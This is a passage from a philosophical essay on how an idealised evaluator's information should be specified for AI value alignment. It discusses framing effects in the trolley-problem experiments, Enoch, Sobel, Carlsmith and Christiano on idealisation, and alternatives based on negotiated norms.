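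Of the philosophers who first saw this kind of problem described in terms of lives saved, 32% chose the gamble, compared with 79% of those who first saw it described in terms of deaths. The figures for other participants were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who reported expertise on this framing effect were not detectably less susceptible to it.

David Mandel defends the participants by suggesting that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". If so, the two descriptions contain different information, and it makes sense to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then affect people's answers to a second problem in the same way. Instead, answers moved closer to an even split after people had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. The researchers accept that the answers might still be reasonable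 for some other reason.

A person who knows that 200 people will live and 600 will die has the same information whichever number she heard first. An ideal reasoner would treat the two descriptions as equivalent, but these experiments suggest that knowing about the bias and being good at arguments are not enough to make a real person do so. A designer therefore can't assume that greater expertise will free an evaluator from the effect of framing, and may have to stipulate that the evaluator is free of it.

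### From cases to principles

Unstable verdicts about the boxcar case would matter less if people's general principles stayed the same. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than to harm them as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the later experiment, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no detectable difference between them.

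Other features of the cases did seem to matter. Philosophers who had considered Drop were more likely than those who had considered Push to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them from a distance (32% versus 22%), though nobody had given either group an argument about it. Among the other participants, seeing Push instead of Drop raised support for the doctrine of double effect from 50% to 60%, even though the two cases do not differ in any way relevant to the doctrine.

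This is a possible problem for reflective equilibrium. If the choice or order of cases affects both a person's judgements and her principles, the two can fit together well and still depend on which case came first. However, the evidence is mixed, and the experiment lasted minutes. An evaluator with more time could rate the cases again after seeing them side by side, which the participants did not do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who spent years on these cases, would change her mind because of their order, but they have no evidence yet of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

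Designers could also randomise the order, so that the average rating doesn't depend on which order they happened to choose. If half of a group sees Switch first and half sees it second, the average will be about 3.7 however many people take part. But that number may not match anyone's considered opinion, and averaging settles a question that the participants might have settled for themselves if they had noticed the conflict.

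### Weaknesses in human supervision of AI

Companies that train AI systems already rely on large numbers of quick human judgements. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), identifies five weaknesses in these judgements: people make biased judgements that vary with context, they hold different values, they have limited attention, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they often lack the expertise to check an AI's work.

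The difficulty of imagining what would have happened otherwise is especially relevant to preference extrapolation, because it means a designer can't reliably avoid a complicated procedure by asking people what they would want if they knew more. To answer, people would have to predict the effect of knowledge they don't have. Someone who has never heard the case for shared property taxes, for example, can hardly say how they would respond to it.

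AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists possible remedies that nobody has yet shown to work well for this purpose. Developers could give more weight to raters who are confident, combine the answers of many raters, or let raters discuss an AI's output before judging it. They could also give people longer to reflect, but each person would make fewer judgements. If the extra time has no more effect on bias than in the boxcar experiment, developers would collect half as much data for little benefit.

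The agenda assumes that an AI's output has a quality that people could in principle discover, so a method is better if it produces more accurate ratings. That works for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. For questions of value, there may be no agreed answer to compare the ratings with. Researchers who don't know which judgement is right can still check whether a person's judgement changes with the order or wording of the cases, but a consistently cruel person could pass that test.

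### Simulating a more reflective person

Several proposals discussed earlier need an AI to predict what someone would think after learning more. A language model can already produce such a prediction if it is given a description of a person and asked what they would conclude after a weekend of discussion. It can easily produce a plausible answer that could still be wrong, so its predictions need to be checked against what real people think after such discussions.

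A deliberative poll would be a reasonable test. Researchers could give a model each participant's first answers and the briefing materials, ask it to predict their final answers, and compare these with the real ones. They would need to use a new poll, since the model might have been trained on the published results of an old one. They should also score the predictions person by person. If 30 of 100 participants switched from gas to wind and another 30 switched from wind to gas, a model that predicted no change would get the totals right but be wrong about 60 people.

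Passing this test would show that the model can predict the effects of a weekend, but CEV or Christiano's chain of Noras would require far more. It would also create a problem when the aim is to idealise people, because a model that accurately predicts real people should reproduce their mistakes. For example, it should predict that a philosopher who sees Push first will judge Switch more harshly. A model of an idealised evaluator should presumably leave that effect out, but then its predictions will differ from what real people say, and researchers can no longer use real people's answers to tell whether it has removed a bias or changed the person's values.

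## Who decides which information the evaluator should have?

Whoever writes the information condition must make many decisions, often without noticing, about which of a person's reactions are biases the evaluator should lose and which are values she should keep. A designer who wants the evaluator to picture every consequence vividly, or to hear the case for abolition before she judges slavery, may well be changing her answer. If he wants these things because he already knows which answer is right, he could write down that answer without using an evaluator.

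### Why idealise?

David Enoch put this challenge to subjectivists in a 2005 paper, "Why Idealize?", and Sobel presents it as a dilemma. Subjectivists could say that whatever a person actually wants is good for her. This fits the spirit of their view but has absurd results. For example, it implies that marrying her high-school sweetheart would be good for a woman who desperately wants to, even if she doesn't know that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Subjectivists could instead rely on what she would want if she were informed, which gives more sensible results. But Enoch's comparison with the watch was meant to show that they can't defend this by saying that information makes her desires more accurate.

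Enoch considers other reasons and rejects most of them. Informed desires may match our judgements about what is good for people, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that, because many other theories could match them too. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them already try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to find. He leaves subjectivists one option: they can admit that people ordinarily make this assumption when they think about value, and propose a revised way of thinking without it. Sobel notes that many subjectivists had already offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

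Sobel replies that the evaluator needs to know what the option would be like, not how good it is. The woman wants a happy marriage, which was never one of her options. If she still wanted to marry this man after seeing accurately what life with him would be like, her desire would be for the real marriage. A subjectivist can therefore hold that desires make things good while giving authority only to desires that are genuinely for their objects.

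Enoch also argues that a person's good must connect with her as she actually is, and that only her actual desires provide this connection. But as Sobel points out, visitors to a town happily ask the locals which restaurants are good, and don't find the tastes they would acquire from the answer alien or threatening. People can also feel alienated from desires they already have, such as a craving for cigarettes. Enoch was not persuaded, and in his reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again observes that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count every actual response.

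Sobel's reason for informing the evaluator also helps us decide which facts she needs. Bernard Williams asked only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately, presumably because nobody needs every truth to picture an option correctly. On this view, the woman in 1915 should know that radium damages bones, because that damage would be one of the effects of drinking the water. The would-be barrister has less need to know that her father praised only lawyers, because she can picture a barrister's working day without knowing that.

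The same reason is less helpful with the rest of the information condition. Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, argued that there are so many ways to idealise someone that we can't choose between them without looking at the results, and that we would then need an independent standard for judging those results. Sobel's answer is the ice-cream test, in which the tester can decide to cleanse the taster's palate without knowing which flavour will win. The tester can do this because everyone agrees that the taste of toothpaste is not part of the taste of lemon sorbet, but it is harder to say which feelings are part of living a particular life. If Nora is homesick throughout her first year in the convent, a designer could treat the homesickness as a leftover from the farm that distorts her experience of the convent, or as part of what being a nun is like for her.

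In the summary of a talk, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have missed that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism itself requires us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right about the different roles, one information condition may not suit them all. A designer might be able to learn what Nora already cares about just by asking her when she is calm and rested, but would have to show her the sea to learn whether she would come to love it.

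### Choosing a procedure without relying on values

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines what he calls idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. The words "and because" exclude theories on which the idealised person merely reports what was valuable anyway.

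In a discussion below the essay, Carlsmith explains that he once hoped to use idealisation without settling which kind of theory of value is true. If value is independent of us and idealised people always recognise it, idealising will find it. If value is independent and they sometimes fail to recognise it, idealising is still our best attempt. And if their attitudes create value, idealising is certain to find it. He came to doubt this argument because it assumes there is a definite procedure to follow.

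This is difficult partly because people with quite different problems all seem to need idealising. Of the eight Carlsmith describes, only Alfred has made a simple factual mistake like Fred's about the diamond. He wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He already knows that the money could save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, and he would give it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these views, and learning more about the cases may not help him decide which.

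Carlsmith suspects that idealisation appeals to people partly because they mistake cases like Denny's for cases like Alfred's. If Denny's brain contained a written list of his values, as a simple program might contain an instruction to maximise paperclips, a designer could add any amount of knowledge and check that the list stayed the same. But the designer could then read the list directly and would hardly need an idealised Denny. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such list, in which case the procedure has to produce one from a tangle of feelings and habits, and the designer has nothing to check the result against.

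This is circular, because the designer needs values to choose the procedure that is supposed to determine values. Even full information, which looks like the most neutral choice because it leaves nothing out, overrides what some people want, since they have little interest in the truth. Giovanni's conflict would also remain if he knew everything. A designer might tell him to prefer simple principles because simple theories have done well in physics. But scientists value simplicity because it helps them find the truth, and if there is no independent truth about value, Giovanni needs some other reason to care about simplicity.

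Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her idealised evaluator read it? She would call it brainwashing beforehand, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. A rule against influences that would have worked whatever their content would exclude a pattern of pixels that could make people believe anything. But it would also exclude people's love for their home towns, which most of us think harmless, because they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. And it might allow the novel, which may work only because of what is in it.

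### Letting people choose for themselves

CEV can answer that people's wishes are to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the designer can ask what procedure each person wants, and nobody has to accept somebody else's idea of improvement.

Carlsmith sees several problems with letting people's actual wishes decide what information the evaluator has. People may have no settled wishes about procedures, in which case their choices would depend on the weather, their breakfast or the books they happen to have read. This approach also gives a person's wishes about procedures authority over everything else she wants. His example is Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most of us are glad if the evaluator loses the cruel desire, but it is not obvious that a wish about one's desires should always override them. A boy who loves drawing might wish he didn't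 because his father thinks it a waste of time, and an evaluator designed to follow that wish would advise him to stop.

People can also choose badly. Someone might be happy to stare at the dangerous pixels, or might ask for a procedure that protects his present beliefs from all criticism. If we object that he would choose differently if he were better informed, we are no longer relying on his actual wishes, and we have to say which better-informed version of him we mean.

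An invented case shows that it helps little to ask better-informed versions of a person which information the evaluator should have. A hospital can either cure one patient of constant agony or spare 5,000 people a mild headache, but not both. Doctors rate the agony at 1,000 and each headache at 1. Two procedures give Denny the same facts in different forms. He feels each person's pain in turn in the vivid procedure, while in the ledger procedure he studies the figures and checks the sums.

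| | Denny after the vivid procedure | Denny after the ledger procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What he would fund | The cure, because no headache came close to the agony | The headaches, because 5,000 is more than 1,000 |
| What he thinks of the other procedure | Nobody can understand agony from a number | Nobody can feel how many 5,000 people are |
| Which procedure he would choose | Vivid | Ledger |

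Write $P(q)$ for the answer to a question $q$ from the evaluator that procedure $P$ produces. The procedure approves itself if

$$P(\text{which procedure should we use?}) = P$$

Both procedures meet this condition, and they still give different answers about the hospital. The actual Denny could choose between them, but his choice might depend on what he had just been doing. He might choose the vivid procedure after visiting a sick friend and the ledger after an evening with his accounts.

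The condition excludes some procedures. For example, it excludes asking a drunk man for his views if he says he would rather answer in the morning. But Carlsmith points out that self-approval is too easy to achieve, since anyone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him grateful for it. The condition may even exclude good procedures, because a wise and modest evaluator might say that somebody wiser should decide, and the procedure that produced her would then fail. A conceited fool would approve of the procedure that produced him, so that procedure would pass.

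Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or have someone check the checkers, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. People usually stop checking when they run out of time or money, but those limits don't apply to a definition of what is valuable, so its author has to pick a stopping point and defend it.

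### Living with several good procedures

A designer who excludes every obviously bad procedure may still have several left that look equally good, which is the problem of indeterminacy. Carlsmith considers the hope that these procedures would all eventually lead to the same conclusions, but he guesses that individuals' conclusions are fairly sensitive to where they start.

He also considers tolerating the vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald. Similarly, he doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, whatever else they disagree about.

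This reply is sensible, and it works for part of the hospital case. Both versions of Denny would fund the patient's cure rather than spare 500 people a headache, and they disagree only when there are more than 1,000 headaches. An AI that consulted both could act confidently below that number and leave the other cases to people. But the reply is least useful when the procedures produce very different answers, which is when the choice of information matters most.

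Agreement might not settle the matter either. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that run some computation. It can explain their appeal only by saying that the computation is "kind of like happiness". The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a field of happy puppies, and can't tell whether the other has seen something precious or gone mad. If every galaxy-sized version of him wanted the machines, he would know that the result didn't depend on which procedure was used, but he might still not trust it. Similarly, he argues, someone deciding whether to have an old dog put down would gain little by asking what the dog would want if it understood the whole universe, because such a creature would have little in common with the dog.

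### Why someone still has to choose

Carlsmith calls his remaining worry passivity. His toy example is the view that a thing is good if you would believe it good with full information. Suppose you get full information and then ask whether pleasure is good. According to the view, you need to find out what you would believe with full information. Since you already have it, that means finding out what you believe now, which is what you were trying to decide. Whatever you come to believe will be correct, but you can't reach a belief by predicting your own verdict.

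Carlsmith accepts that theories based on desires can avoid this loop, since people often want things without having decided to. He thinks the loop still shows that it is a mistake to treat every choice as an attempt to match somebody else's. One of his friends was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject both that self and the procedure that produced it. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide what to do about it.

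An obvious objection is that if people can reject any idealised self they dislike, they can no longer be wrong about what to value. They can still be mistaken about how to get what they value, as Alfred was. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer to the objection, though he is moderately optimistic that choosing which idealised selves to reject need not be arbitrary.

He prefers to treat hypothetical selves as advisers. He often consults a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary. If it built a civilisation of ghosts who altered their own minds, he would defer to them at first, but less as they became harder to understand. This is a reasonable way for a person to use a thought experiment, but it is harder to build into an AI that acts directly on the evaluator's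 verdict, because no one is left to decline the advice. The designer would have to give an actual person the power to reject the verdict, much as Yudkowsky considered doing with the Last Judge.

### Small steps, each approved in advance

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that an idealised self's judgements don't define what is good, but thought them a useful guide. People who are busy competing or fending off catastrophe are badly placed to work out what is good. But they may be able to describe a version of themselves without those pressures whom they would trust more, including on how to idealise further. Christiano didn't want to accept just any procedure that approves itself, and hoped to avoid doing so by taking "little baby steps", with each version of the person approving the next.

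This differs from self-approval because the approval comes before the change. A Denny who had been brainwashed into loving paperclips would look back and approve, but today's Denny would refuse the first session. Today's Denny would agree to get a good night's sleep before deciding about the hospital, and the rested Denny might agree to read the medical evidence. Small steps also give some protection against manipulation, as in Christiano's chain of Noras.

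The method is less useful when Denny is torn between the vivid procedure and the ledger, because asking which he approves of only restates the problem. Christiano says much the same about the simple form of his proposal. It quickly loses its value once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems and face hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best, and eventually about what is good.

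He adds that even the simple steps involve values. A person has conflicting desires, and different improvements may strengthen different ones. The effect is easier to see in groups, where early improvements can change who has power. Suppose five siblings inherit a farm and all agree that the two eldest should study agriculture before the family decides what to do with it. Without deceiving anyone, the two eldest would return able to win every argument with the other three. More self-control could similarly strengthen Denny's careful plans and weaken his sudden generosity.

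### Doing without an idealised evaluator

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of aiming for extrapolated preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms. This avoids having to predict what anyone would want after centuries of thought.

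Negotiation still requires someone to decide what people should know. Suppose patients, doctors and insurers are negotiating whether a medical assistant may recommend expensive treatments. If only the insurers know how well the treatments work, the patients may accept a rule they would otherwise reject. Somebody therefore has to decide what the negotiators learn beforehand and who explains it to them. This choice is more manageable than deciding what an idealised evaluator should know, because the negotiators are real people who can say what they don't understand and can reopen the agreement if they later find out they were missing something.

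*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standards people apply to behaviour in particular settings. A remark that is appropriate from a comedy-writing assistant may be inappropriate from a customer-service assistant. An AI could learn much about these standards from how people react, without consulting an idealised version of anyone.

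But people can react only to what they notice. If the installation software hides its error messages, its users will think it is behaving appropriately. Whoever decides what the users see then chooses the information. Existing standards can also be bad. An AI that fitted in well among slaveholders in 1800 would have helped to run the plantations. People who want to change a standard often say that its supporters are ignoring something important, such as what slavery is like for the slaves. This is a modest form of idealisation, and it is hard to see how anyone could criticise a widely accepted standard without something like it.

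*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* keeps part of the idealised target, as its title suggests. Its accuracy requirement would rule out the forged chart on Fred's island, but someone must still separate aspirations from flaws. Harriet has done this herself by wishing she weren't cruel. Denny's case is harder because his strong reaction to the patient in agony could be admirable sympathy or a failure to count the other 5,000 people. The vivid procedure and the ledger would classify it differently.

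*Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing has a single endpoint, which removes the need to choose one final answer. If Nora could flourish in the convent, at sea or on the farm, an AI can help her with whichever she picks without ranking them. But she can pick only from the lives she knows about, so an AI that helps her explore her options still has to decide which lives to mention and how much to show her of each.
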